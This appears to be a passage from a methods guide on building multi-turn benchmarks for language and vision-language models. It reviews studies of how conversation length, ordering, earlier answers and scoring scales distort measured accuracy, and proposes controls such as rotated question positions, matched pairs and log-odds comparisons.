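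A model may do worse with a long history because it fails to find the evidence. To test for other causes, Du, Tian and colleagues made the evidence as easy to find as possible in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025). They used text problems with all the evidence at the start, the question at the end, and up to 30,000 tokens of filler in between. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the evidence and question word for word.

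With the longest filler, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, but its accuracy on them was 24.2% lower than without filler. This doesn't fully rule out a retrieval failure, since a model that can recite a passage on request may still fail to retrieve it while solving the problem.

Du and colleagues therefore also masked the filler, so that the model couldn't read it at all. The only difference from the short version was a gap of up to 30,000 positions between evidence and question. Accuracy still fell:

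| Task | Llama, no gap | Llama, 30,000 | Mistral, no gap | Mistral, 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three listed numbers | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| School mathematics | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| General knowledge | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| Programming | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

Masking doesn't rule out the distance between the evidence and the question as a cause. In another experiment, Du and colleagues held that distance constant by putting blank spaces before the evidence and keeping the evidence right next to the question. Llama still lost up to 20 points and Mistral up to 17. Together, the two experiments strongly suggest that length can hurt these models even when they don't have to search for the evidence.

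The case is weaker for the commercial models, which Du and colleagues tested only with blank spaces between evidence and question. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points in school mathematics, 1 in general knowledge and none in adding numbers, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points in mathematics. Claude's general knowledge score fell from 82.2% to 14.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so many of its replies probably contained no usable answer. Claude's scores for adding numbers match its scores for programming at every length, which suggests a copying error.

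These models are also old by now. In *MMLongCite* (2025), which tests long inputs with images, Gemini-3-Pro's scores barely changed as inputs got longer, while open models' scores fell sharply on tasks that required finding precise evidence.

In *More Images, More Problems?*, Das, Bulat and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of the number of images from that of the number of tokens. Three open models had to count objects across ten images, three of which contained the objects. The researchers averaged neighboring image tokens together, which shortened the input but kept all ten images. Cutting the tokens to between a quarter and an eighth of the original number improved every model's accuracy. As a control, blurring the images without shortening the input brought no such gain.

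Das and colleagues conclude that input length, not the number of images, causes most of the drop in accuracy. Their experiment supports the claim about length, but it never varied the number of images while holding the token count fixed, so it can't isolate the effect of adding images. Accuracy also dropped sharply when the objects were spread over more images, so combining information from several images is a separate difficulty.

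The content of an irrelevant picture also seems to matter. In *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), 13 models answered questions with a picture from a different question, and their accuracy was a median of 5.0 points lower than with no picture. Random noise instead of a picture made a median difference of only 2.1 points. A designer can include both kinds of filler image to compare the effect of extra tokens with that of a distracting picture.

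*When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) found that irrelevant text lowers accuracy on questions about pictures and usually makes models answer "yes" less often. If most of the correct answers in a yes-or-no test are "no", longer filler could therefore raise the score. Making "yes" the correct answer to half the questions prevents this.

### When the filler is a conversation

Blank spaces isolate the effect of length, but they don't resemble real conversation. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context*, Hankache, Acheampong and colleagues (2025) asked models 198 difficult science questions after 4,000 to 64,000 tokens of earlier conversation. The questions didn't depend on that conversation, so again the models didn't need to find anything in it.

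With real chats as filler, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 52.4% with no history to 45.3% with 4,000 tokens of history, and was still 45.8% with 64,000. Nearly all of the loss came from having any history. Designers should include a short irrelevant history as a baseline, because comparing only an empty history with a very long one would make the loss look like an effect of length.

Other histories consisted of earlier quiz questions with their answers, either from science or from subjects such as law and history. The instructions for answering came only at the start, or both at the start and right before the test question. Gemini Flash scored 47.6% without a history and as follows after 64,000 tokens:

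| Earlier questions | Instructions only at the start | Instructions repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 34.0% | 47.5% |
| Other subjects | 12.8% | 43.8% |

Changing the subject lowers scores by 21 points when the instructions are far away, but by less than 4 when they are repeated. Hankache and colleagues read the replies and found that the main problem was formatting, with models often giving answers in a form the scoring program couldn't read. So most of the drop has little to do with scientific ability. The effects of changing the subject and of distance from the instructions also don't simply add up, and the eight-version design would misattribute their combined effect.

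Longer conversations can even appear to help. Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026), in *Is Length Really A Liability?*, asked three small text models 999 yes-or-no questions, either immediately or as the last of 6, 11, 16 or 21 turns. They used four kinds of filler, from simple confirmations to misleading remarks. With Phi-4-mini, the ratio of right to wrong answers rose with conversation length, whatever the filler. With Qwen2.5-7B, the trend depended on the filler, and the ratio fell when the filler was misleading.

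DeepSeek-7B improved the most, with simple confirmations as filler, but its score without filler was suspiciously low. Without filler, it got 14% right and 44% wrong, and answered "I don't know" to most of the rest. Only a quarter of its attempted answers were right, though guessing should get about half right. The filler may have shown it how to answer rather than improved its knowledge.

### Cutting the history short

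Another way to vary length is to remove old turns instead of adding filler. *VisGym* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with four tasks, such as finding a way through a maze, in which the model sees a new picture after each action. The model received the current turn, the last two turns, the last four, or the whole history.

Performance generally improved with up to about four turns of history, then dropped with the full history. Old turns can show which moves failed, but they also contain outdated pictures. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, did better with longer histories in the maze, though worse in a sliding-block puzzle, and GPT-5 did better with them in a task about rotating matchsticks.

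This comparison helps application developers decide how many turns to keep. It doesn't isolate length, because cutting the history also removes information and the model's own earlier mistakes. Replacing the old images with blank ones of the same size, while keeping the text, would show whether outdated images are the problem. In a memory test, cutting may also delete the evidence needed to answer, which makes refusal the right response.

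### Rotating the questions

A benchmark also needs to control where each test question falls in the conversation. If it always asks about memory after 12 turns and tests refusal after 48, the refusal score includes the effect of 36 extra turns. ConvBench, for example, tests perception, then reasoning, then creative writing, because each task builds on the one before. As a result, creative writing always comes last.

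A designer who wants to compare abilities can rotate them through the positions:

| Order | After 12 turns | After 24 turns | After 36 turns | After 48 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Memory | Updating | Refusal | Reasoning |
| 2 | Updating | Reasoning | Memory | Refusal |
| 3 | Reasoning | Refusal | Updating | Memory |
| 4 | Refusal | Memory | Reasoning | Updating |

Each ability appears once in every position and directly follows every other ability exactly once. The second property matters if the questions share one conversation instead of each getting a fresh copy of the history.

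All the evidence has to come within the first 12 turns, since a question about the new price of a mug can't come before the user has mentioned that price. The later turns contain only filler. With 200 conversations, 50 would follow each order, and each ability would have 50 questions in every position. The designer can then plot a separate length curve for each ability, and no conversation drops out.

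## Controlling for question difficulty

A model may score lower on update questions than on memory questions simply because the update questions are harder. In the shortest MemLens histories, GPT-5.4 scored 22 points lower on update questions than on single-fact questions, and it scored 18 points lower when it received only the evidence. So most of the gap was present even without filler to search through.

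A designer can ask the same question outside the conversation, compare two conversations that share a question, or estimate each question's difficulty from many models' answers.

### The same question in one message

If a model calculates the total price of the mugs correctly 90% of the time in the single-turn version of the question and 60% of the time in conversation, the difficulty of the question itself accounts for about 10 of the 40 percentage points missing from the conversation score.

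The best-known experiment of this kind is text-only. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, took 90 to 120 existing problems for each of six tasks: writing Python functions, querying databases, calling other programs, solving school mathematics, captioning tables and summarizing documents. They then split each problem into pieces. One asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. The goal, the rate and the melting each become a separate piece. Fifteen models received the problems in three forms:

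- Whole: the original problem in one message.
- List: all the pieces as bullet points in one message.
- Piece by piece: a simulated user reveals at most one piece per turn, and the model replies each time.

With ten runs for each combination, this came to more than 200,000 conversations. Scores were on average 39% lower, in relative terms, when problems were given piece by piece than when they were given whole. On this measure, GPT-4.1's drops from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries and from 26.5 to 13.3 on summaries both count as a loss of about half. The paper's introduction also describes a fall from 90% to 65%, but this doesn't match its results table, where no model averages more than about 78% across the six tasks even with whole problems.

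When given the pieces as a list, models reached 95.1% of their score on the whole problem. This rules out lost information and harder wording as explanations for the 39% drop. Some of the agreement was built in, because Laban and colleagues had discarded problems on which models scored less than 80% as well with the list as with the whole problem in trial runs. But the comparison between the list and the piece-by-piece form is still sound, since both contain the same pieces. The three weakest models scored only 86% to 92% as well with the list as with the whole problem, so rewording explains a little of their loss.

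The list leaves several explanations open. The model may lose track of pieces as they arrive, its own premature answers may mislead it, or the longer input may hurt its performance. Another condition narrows these down by having the user repeat all the pieces in one final message. GPT-4o averaged 93.0 on four tasks when given whole problems, 59.1 when given them piece by piece, and 76.6 with the final repetition. Losing track of the pieces can hardly explain the remaining 16-point gap, because the model had just received them all again. However, the final message also told the model that its earlier solutions were wrong, which may have separately affected its score.

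Multiple turns alone don't cause the drop. When GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini received a German document two sentences at a time, they translated it no worse than when they received it all at once. The models could translate each message separately, whereas a new condition in a programming problem can change the entire solution.

Laban and colleagues also measured how much scores vary across the ten runs of each problem. They define aptitude, or best-case performance, as the 90th percentile of the ten scores and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles, then average both over all problems. For example, a model that averages 60% on ten problems might solve six of them in every run and the other four in none, which gives an aptitude of 60 and an unreliability of 0. It might instead solve nine of them in six or seven runs out of ten and the last one never, which gives an aptitude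 of 90 and an unreliability of 90.

The real results look more like the second pattern. When problems were given piece by piece instead of whole, best-case performance fell by 16%, while unreliability more than doubled. But the unreliability measure exaggerates this contrast. In four of the six tasks, answers are either right or wrong, so any problem that a model solves between two and eight times out of ten gets the maximum unreliability of 100. A model that drops from ten successes to seven will therefore look extremely unreliable, whatever the cause.

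Newer models still show the effect. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reran the whole and piece-by-piece forms and found losses from 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna to 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. GPT-4o lost 19.3 points in their rerun, compared with about 28 in the original experiment. The difference is probably in part because they scored only the final answer and used different settings, so losses from different papers shouldn't be compared directly.

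Splitting a question can also change the task for systems that search documents before answering. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) points out that the search may find different documents for the pieces than for the whole question, even when the content is the same.

Many requests have no single right answer, so accuracy can't be compared. For these, *TurnWise* has a judge model choose between two answers by the same model, one given to the request alone and one given after several turns on related topics. If the earlier turns make no difference, the answer given after them should win 50% of the time. It won 47.6% of the time for GPT-5.2, 40.2% for GPT-5 Chat and 34.0% for Olmo 3.1 32B.

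Comparing each model's conversational answers with its own single-turn answers removes much of the influence of general ability. Llama 3.1 8B won only 18.7% of comparisons with GPT-4's single-turn answers, but 40.2% against its own, the same as GPT-5 Chat. However, a win rate doesn't show how much worse the losing answers were. Unlike the comparison with GPT-4, the self-comparison also doesn't correct for answer length, so a judge biased toward long answers could penalize a model for being briefer in conversation.

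### Pairs that share a question

A single-turn counterpart differs from the conversation in many ways, whereas the two conversations in a matched pair differ in only one, as when a refusal question is paired with an answerable version of it.

ReTurn, a benchmark that Sun, Gu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *When History Helps and Hurts*, combines both controls. It has 7,000 tasks in 3,500 matched pairs, and each task also has a single-turn counterpart. The evidence is in short video clips or their sound. Four kinds of task, which the benchmark calls operations, test whether a model connects the right question with the right clip. With mugs, they would look like this:

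| Operation | Earlier in the conversation | Last message | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconfirm | "How many red mugs are there?", with a clip showing three | A new clip showing three, and "Answer my first question for this clip" | 3 |
| Reground | The same question, with a clip showing five | The same as in Reconfirm | 3 |
| Retrieve | A clip showing three red mugs, and a question about something else | A clip of a bicycle, and "How many red mugs were in the first clip?" | 3 |
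| Rebind | The same as in Retrieve | A clip showing five red mugs, and the same question | 3 |

Reconfirm and Reground both use an earlier question with new evidence. A model can pass Reconfirm by repeating its old answer, but not Reground. Retrieve and Rebind both ask a new question about earlier evidence, and Rebind adds a current clip with a tempting wrong answer. The question, the evidence and the right answer are the same within each pair, so question difficulty can't explain a difference in scores.

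Sun and colleagues tested 13 models on 5,000 of the tasks. Four of the models take images and text, three take audio and six take both. Median accuracy on open-ended questions was 93.7% with direct input and 72.3% in conversation. In the long, five-clip conversations, the medians were 79.5% for Reconfirm versus 48.5% for Reground, and 78.9% for Retrieve versus 19.9% for Rebind.

These medians make the first contrast look larger than it is for most models, because each median may come from a different model. Comparing each model with itself in the full results gives a median loss of 11 points from Reconfirm to Reground, rather than 31, and 48 points from Retrieve to Rebind, rather than 59. A conflicting current clip therefore lowers scores much more than an outdated earlier answer does. The four vision-language models handle a conflicting clip better than the group as a whole, with medians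 of 78% for Retrieve and 53% for Rebind.

Separate probes tested whether the models could still recall the earlier question. Qwen3-Omni could repeat it in 96.8% of the Reground conversations but answered correctly in only 81.8%. Repeating the question in the last message raised accuracy to 95.2%, so the model usually had access to the question but didn't always apply it to the new clip. MiniCPM-o 4.5 could repeat the question in only 60.5% of cases, and its accuracy rose 34 points with the reminder, so recall seems to be a larger part of its problem. Because the probes were separate requests, they can't show whether recall failed in any particular wrong answer.

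For Rebind, Sun and colleagues replaced the current clip with another that suggested a different wrong answer. Qwen3-Omni's accuracy changed little, from 52.6% to 51.7%, but the number of answers that matched the new clip rose from 1 to 374 out of 1,024. Many of its errors therefore came from answering about the wrong clip, which accuracy alone would not have shown.

The median loss when moving from direct input to conversation was 6.8 points in short conversations, which have two clips, and 34.5 points in long ones. The two sets are not matched item by item, and the long set has different tasks and differently built histories, so the contrast isn't a clean measure of the effect of length, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge.

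They also steered development toward questions that models could answer directly and that showed a measurable effect of history. The sizes of the losses are therefore a poor guide to how often ordinary conversations go wrong. The estimates also depend on the scoring. When a different judge model with simpler instructions marked a sample of the answers, Qwen3-Omni's estimated loss in conversation shrank from 17 points to 11.

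### When the answer format adds difficulty

The same question can be easy in one format and hard in another. ReTurn has open-ended and multiple-choice versions of every task. For the median model, the two scores differ by 2.5 points overall but by 24.4 points on Reground, where 11 of the 13 models do worse with multiple choice.

This is surprising because options usually help, but in Reconfirm and Reground they appear only in the earlier message. The model has to remember that B stood for "three" as well as what the question was. In a sample of 128 Reground tasks, repeating only the options in the last message raised Qwen3-Omni's score from 57.8% to 99.2%, while repeating only the question raised it to 72.7%. For MiniCPM-o 4.5, repeating the options added 62.5 points and repeating the question added 12.5.

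Some models scored far below the 25% they would get by guessing. MiniCPM-V 4.5, for example, got 8.0% of the long multiple-choice Reground tasks right. It probably repeated the letter it had chosen for the first clip, which is wrong in Reground. A designer who tested memory with open-ended questions and updating with multiple choice could mistake this kind of effect for a weakness in updating. Repeating the options next to every question avoids this problem.

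### Estimating difficulty from many models' answers

Sometimes a designer inherits a finished benchmark without counterparts or pairs. Item response theory, which test designers developed for exams, estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test taker together. Here the test takers are models. In the two-parameter version, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is:

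P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty, both on the same scale. When they are equal, the chance is 50%. The parameter a, called discrimination, sets how sharply the chance rises with ability. With a = 1, a model of ability 1 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. With a = 2, these become 88% and 12%. The one-parameter version, which *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) uses for language models, gives all questions the same discrimination.

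A program finds the values that best fit the table of right and wrong answers. A model can then get credit for answering hard questions even if it received more of them than another model did.

The method can't by itself distinguish a hard question from one that tests an ability all the models lack. If every model is bad at updating, update questions will get a high b, just as they would if their pictures were blurry. The estimates may also be unreliable, because with 13 models, each question has only 13 right-or-wrong results from which to estimate two unknowns.

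Testing the same question under several conditions helps with the first problem. *Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory* (Uebayashi, Masui et al., 2026) fitted such a model to answers from 24 vision-language models. Each question comes with its image and text, with only one of them, or with neither. The formula has separate terms for what the image, the text and only the combination contribute. This identified questions that don't need both, even when half of the test consisted of questions deliberately spoiled by swapping in the wrong image or text.

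Their questions are single-turn, but a designer could ask each question in one message and in conversation, instead of with and without the image. The single-message answers would set the difficulty of each question, and a separate term would estimate the added effect of the conversation.

*Beyond Context Length* (2026) instead predicts scores from each question's input length, the amount of evidence it needs, how widely that evidence is spread and the depth of reasoning. This method can show whether models score lower on update questions because those questions need more evidence, but it can't correct for a property that nobody measured, such as how hard a hat is to recognize.

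### When equal drops are not equal

Suppose accuracy in conversation falls from 95% to 85% on memory questions and from 55% to 45% on updating questions. Both lose 10 points, but the error rate on memory questions triples, from 5% to 15%, while the error rate on updating questions rises by less than a quarter, from 45% to 55%.

Log-odds capture this difference. The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm:

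log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

The fall from 95% to 85% is 1.21 in log-odds, and the fall from 55% to 45% is 0.40. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) prefer this scale for comparing effects on model behavior, because changes from 1% to 2%, from 33% to 50% and from 96% to 98% all roughly double the odds. Item response theory also uses this scale. If a conversation makes every question harder by the same amount, say 1 unit with discrimination a = 1, a score of 95% falls to 87% and a score of 55% falls to 31%. In percentage points, the second ability appears to suffer three times as much.

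The choice can reverse a conclusion. These are GPT-5.4's losses in MemLens when it moves from the evidence alone to the shortest full histories:

| | Evidence only | Full history | Loss in points | Relative loss | Loss in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts | 94.3% | 69.5% | 24.8 | 26% | 1.98 |
| Updates | 75.9% | 47.4% | 28.5 | 38% | 1.25 |

By points and by relative loss, the longer input hurts updating more. By log-odds, it hurts memory for single facts more.

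The right scale depends on the case. If the history makes a model miss the evidence in a quarter of all conversations, and it can't guess, every score falls by a quarter of its value and the relative loss is the fairest measure. If the history makes every question somewhat harder, the change in log-odds is better. The drop in percentage points shows how many more wrong answers a user will get. A designer who doesn't know how the history affects the model should report all three and be cautious when they lead to different conclusions.

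Psychologists have the same problem with memory tests. According to *Illustrations of interactions needed when investigating sleep*, changing the scale can create or remove a difference between two effects unless the results cross over. ReTurn's results cross over in long open-ended conversations, where Qwen3-VL scores higher than MiniCPM-V 4.5 on Reground (63.8% vs. 28.8%) but lower on Rebind (23.0% vs. 68.4%). A change of scale that preserves the order of scores cannot remove this crossover, so it is good evidence that the two operations make different demands.

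A ceiling can also hide a difference in difficulty, because a model can score 100% on two sets of questions even if one is much harder. The floor effect seen with Phi4-Multimodal in MemLens also appears in ReTurn. InternVL3.5 fell from 81.1% with direct input to 8.7% on long Reconfirm, so the conflict in Reground could hardly lower its score further (7.7%).

Statistical tests don't necessarily reveal ceiling and floor effects. In the simulations in *Robustness of statistical methods*, these effects pushed a real difference toward zero and also narrowed its confidence interval, so the result looks like precise evidence that there is no difference.

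Log-odds don't solve this either, because they are infinite at 0% and 100%. *ProactBench* (2026) adds 0.5 to both the number of right answers and the number of wrong ones before calculating them. The results are then finite, but a small change in the number of right answers can still shift them a lot. With 90 questions, 90 right answers give 5.20, while 88 give 3.57.

Random guessing on multiple-choice questions with four options gives an average score of 25%, so a fall from 35% to 25% may mean that a model has lost everything it knew. The three-parameter formula in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) accounts for guessing by setting the curve's minimum to one divided by the number of options.

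It is better to avoid scores near the ends of the scale. A designer can do this by running the single-turn counterparts first and choosing memory and update questions with similar scores, perhaps between 70% and 90%. This leaves room for scores to fall in conversation, and the three ways of measuring a loss will disagree less when both abilities start from similar scores. The final test should use fresh runs of the counterparts, because some questions will have scored in that range by luck.

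## Controlling for the earlier answers in the conversation

When the conversation history contains each model's own answers, two models can receive identical questions but take different tests. If one model responded to the photo with "Eight lovely mugs!" and another with "Nice collection!", only the first has a wrong count in its history.

### Whose replies go into the history

A fixed history removes this difference, but it gives each model earlier replies it didn't write. If these prewritten replies are better than the model's own would have been, the model can copy them as examples.

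A history made up of the model's own answers is more realistic, but it lets one early mistake count several times. If three later questions depend on the number of mugs, a model that miscounts once may get all three wrong.

Self-generated histories cause two further problems. Models that write longer replies have to search longer histories. Designers also usually write the user's messages in advance, so these can fail to fit the model's replies. For example, "Great, and what do those seven cost?" is a natural follow-up to a correct count, but if the model counted eight, the message gives it the correct number.

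Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *MULTIVERSE*, compared the two kinds of history across 18 vision-language models. Their benchmark has 647 conversations of about four turns, each about one picture. GPT-4o wrote both sides of the conversations, and it also marks the tested models' answers, with its own replies as the reference. These are some of the scores, out of 100, with GPT-4o's replies as the history:

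| | Turn 1 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.6 | 49.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 52.1 | 46.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.1 | 50.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 9.1 | 31.8 |

The models have no conversation history at turn 1, so their scores there measure unaided performance. LLaVA-1.5-7B's score more than triples by turn 4, although the later questions are meant to be harder. It probably reuses facts and phrasing from GPT-4o's replies. Qwen2.5-VL-72B has the best score of all 18 models at turn 1 but falls behind a much smaller model from the same family by turn 4. The supplied replies may therefore affect the ranking as well as the scores.

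Most models did much worse with self-generated histories. Qwen2.5-VL-72B had the largest loss, which the paper gives as both "-44.64%" and "-44.64". The loss can't be in points, because the model averaged 47.95 with the supplied history of GPT-4o's replies, and losing 44.64 points would leave about 3. Its first answer should score about the same with either history, so the average would be about 13 even if every later answer scored 0. If the loss is relative, the model averaged about 27 overall and 18 on the later turns, compared with 47 on those turns with GPT-4o's replies.

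It seems unlikely that the model's own mistakes explain all of this. Without GPT-4o's replies, the model also had no examples of the answers that GPT-4o would score highly as the judge, and some of the user's messages may no longer have fitted the conversation. Lee and colleagues suggest that the two models differ in linguistic style. Marking the same answers with a different judge model would help test this.

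Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) swapped conversation histories between models in *KnowMT-Bench*, a text-only test about medicine, finance and law. Weaker models gave more accurate final answers after GPT-4o's replies than after their own. After replies from the much weaker Qwen-2.5-7B, GPT-4o stated more correct facts but also made many more false claims. Designers who use a fixed history should therefore try replies from at least two sources and check whether the ranking of models changes. They could also keep the replies nearly empty, as Ren and colleagues did for photos in MemLens.

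### One conversation or four copies

The test questions can also affect each other if the designer asks all four in one conversation instead of giving each its own copy of the history. Suppose the memory question is "How many mugs are in the photo?" and the reasoning question about the total price comes next. A model that has correctly answered "seven" no longer needs to find the photo, while one that has wrongly answered "eight" may multiply by eight without looking again.

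The effect can go either way. Here are two imaginary models that always find the new price, multiply correctly and reuse any count they have already given:

| | Number of mugs | Total price, separate copy | Total price, asked after the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlooks the photo unless the question mentions it | 90% | 70% | 90% |
| Counts carefully only when it has to calculate something | 70% | 90% | 70% |

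Asking for the count first raises the first model's reasoning score by 20 points and lowers the second's by the same amount. Asking each question in a separate copy of the conversation removes both effects, because neither model has given a count when it receives the reasoning question.

A shared conversation can also distort the results without changing the average score on any question. Suppose a memory question and a reasoning question both depend on the number of mugs, and a model counts them correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors each time it looks. It gets both questions right 64% of the time if each is asked in a separate copy of the conversation, but 80% of the time if they share a conversation and it reuses its first count. Memory and reasoning would then look like a single ability, although the correlation comes from asking one question after the other.

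Deleting the model's answer but leaving the question in isn't enough, because questions contain hints too. For example, "What does a mug cost now?" suggests that the price has changed.

Asking each question in a separate copy of the conversation needn't take much more compute, because asking four questions in a row also means processing four long inputs. If the history includes the model's own replies, the designer should have the model write them once, save the conversation and make four copies. If the model writes new replies for each question, each question will follow a different history.

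### Inserting correct answers

Liu, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *ConvBench*, ask their questions in sequence on purpose and then measure how much each earlier answer matters. Each of their 577 conversations has one picture and three questions. The first tests perception, the second reasoning and the third creation, such as writing something based on the picture. Each model goes through the conversations under three conditions:

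- The history contains the model's own answers.
- A correct perception answer replaces the model's own.
- Correct perception and reasoning answers replace the model's own.

Let R be the reasoning score and C the creation score, with a subscript for the condition. The effects are then:

effect of perception on reasoning = R₂ − R₁

effect of perception on creation = C₂ − C₁

effect of reasoning on creation = C₃ − C₂

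The last formula compares two conditions that both include the correct perception answer, so only the reasoning answer differs. The main scores are the percentage of cases in which a judge model, ChatGPT-3.5, prefers the tested model's answer to the human-checked reference:

| | R₁ | R₂ | C₁ | C₂ | C₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 39.3 | 47.3 | 37.6 | 37.8 | 39.0 |
| Claude | 39.2 | 45.9 | 34.3 | 39.0 | 39.2 |
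| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 18.0 | 32.8 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 32.1 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 11.3 | 27.6 | 9.5 | 18.2 | 22.9 |

Liu and colleagues report that, on average, a correct perception answer raised the reasoning score by 11.21 points and the creation score by 5.31, and that a correct reasoning answer raised the creation score by another 6.96. However, averaging the individual results they list gives about 5.6 and 5.4 for the two effects on creation. With correct perception, GPT-4V's creation score rose only from 37.61% to 37.78%, which is one more win in 577 conversations.

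The judge also marked the answers from 0 to 10. On this scale, correct perception raised both reasoning and creation scores by 1.25 on average, but correct reasoning lowered creation scores by 0.39. Liu and colleagues suggest that marks out of 10 miss subtle differences. The effect of perception on reasoning appears with both scoring methods, but the effect of reasoning on creation depends on which one the judge uses.

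An inserted answer changes more than accuracy, though. For the mugs, it might read "The photo shows three red mugs and four blue ones, seven in all." The model can then take the counts and the total from the text instead of looking at the photo and adding up the two colors. A weaker model can also imitate the polished style of the reference answers, which GPT-4V drafted and people refined, in its next answer.

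The earlier answers may also affect the judge, which receives all three answers even when it scores only the reasoning. A better first answer could make the second look better. Showing the judge only the answer it scores would prevent this.

A designer can estimate these side effects from conversations in which the model's perception answer was already correct. Inserting the reference answer there corrects no mistake, so a consistent gain must come from the reference's style, its hints or the judge. A more precise intervention changes only the mistake, turning "Eight lovely mugs!" into "Seven lovely mugs!" and leaving the rest of the model's reply unchanged.

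Chen and colleagues also tried the reverse, inserting wrong answers. They chose 85 questions that GPT-4o answered well when asked alone and altered the previous turn. A correct but unrelated statement did the least harm, an unrelated error did more, and an error related to the question did by far the most. By the same logic, a wrong count of the mugs should harm the answer about the total price much more than a wrong train time would. GPT-4o had initially made no false claims on these questions, so any rerun would probably produce some, but this can't explain why related errors did more harm than unrelated ones.

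### When a model sees its own answers

*Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a model can see its own earlier answers. GPT-4o interviewed models about pictures, using a list of what each picture contains. Five models answered while seeing either the whole conversation or only the current question.

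The models hallucinated more when they could see the conversation. A hallucination measure based on a judge model's ratings rose by 11.7 percentage points, while the share of the picture's real objects that the models mentioned fell by 5.7 points. A measure of the editing needed to correct a model's account of the picture rose by 31.7. But this measure also penalizes omissions, so part of its rise may reflect the objects that the models no longer mentioned.

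Without the conversation history, 21–25% of the objects that the models mentioned after the opening turns weren't in the picture. With the history, this share started near 26%, rose to 30–32% in the first third of the conversation and then stayed around 30%. The researchers explain that models repeat and elaborate on their earlier claims instead of describing new parts of the picture.

This is plausible, but the history also contains the interviewer's questions, some of which have false premises, such as "What is the man using to eat the cake?" when there is no man in the image. A model that later mentions the man may have taken him from the question. The history also makes the input longer, but it keeps growing after the rate levels off, which is some evidence against length as the main cause. A better control would keep all the questions and replace only the model's replies.

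### Replacing replies with "Acknowledged"

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, a text-only study from September 2026, includes this kind of control. Li and colleagues took conversations in which a user reveals a problem piece by piece, the format that Laban and colleagues introduced. They kept the user's messages, replaced every assistant reply before the last with "Acknowledged" and had the same model write a new final answer.

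Across 2,973 conversations with five models and six kinds of task, the average score rose by 0.027 (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.041), from 0.550 to 0.577. This gain is small compared with the average loss of about 0.19 when the five models received problems piece by piece instead of whole.

The average combines large effects in opposite directions. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that required calling other programs but fell by 0.133 on coding tasks, perhaps because the earlier replies contained useful drafts. DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by 0.149. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. So a model's own replies are often useful, and a designer can't assume that a history without them gives a cleaner measure of ability.

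"Acknowledged" is also much shorter than a normal reply, so the gain could have come from the shorter history. To check, the researchers repeated the word until it matched the length of each original reply. On a subset of 264 conversations, the short replacement raised scores by 0.069 and the length-matched one by 0.068. These gains are larger than 0.027 because the subset contains different conversations. Shortening therefore doesn't seem to explain the gain, but a moderate effect of length is still possible because the 95% interval for the difference between the two versions runs from −0.039 to 0.035.

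### What selecting failures does

The same study also replaced one reply at a time and let the model rewrite every reply after it. This was done for 237 conversations in which the model had done well on the whole problem but badly on the piece-by-piece version. At least one replacement raised the score in 151 of them (63.7%).

The way the conversations were selected makes it hard to tell whether a model's own replies cause nearly two-thirds of its failures in conversation. In 157 of the conversations, the answer could only be right or wrong, and every original answer was wrong. Replacing the earlier replies therefore couldn't lower those scores, but a rerun that was right by chance would raise them.

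Each conversation also had about six chances to improve. Suppose that simply rerunning a failed conversation, with no replacement at all, succeeded 15% of the time. The chance of at least one success in six independent attempts would be:

1 − 0.85⁶ = 62%

The true rate for unedited reruns may be lower than 15%, but the models' answers varied between runs, even at a setting meant to minimize randomness. When the researchers repeated 60 of the replacements with the largest effects, only 43 gave the same kind of result (better, worse or unchanged) in all three runs.

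The figure also combines tasks marked right or wrong with tasks scored on a graded scale. Of the 157 conversations with a right or wrong answer, 76 (48.4%) improved at least once. The other 75 that improved must therefore be among the 80 conversations with graded scores, a rate of 94%. Any rise in a graded score counts as an improvement, however small, but ignoring changes of 0.01 or less removes only three conversations from the total.

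A fairer test would rerun each unedited conversation as many times as the edited one and compare how often each improves. It would also include conversations that originally succeeded, to measure how often a replacement does harm. The gain of 0.027 was measured on both successes and failures, so it better estimates the average effect of removing a model's replies.

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) studied real text conversations and found that replacing earlier replies with one-sentence summaries often left the quality of new answers about the same. A judge model found that 14.3% of GPT-5.2's replies carried over an error or habit from an earlier reply. In 96 of these cases, the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and the judge no longer found the problem in any of them.

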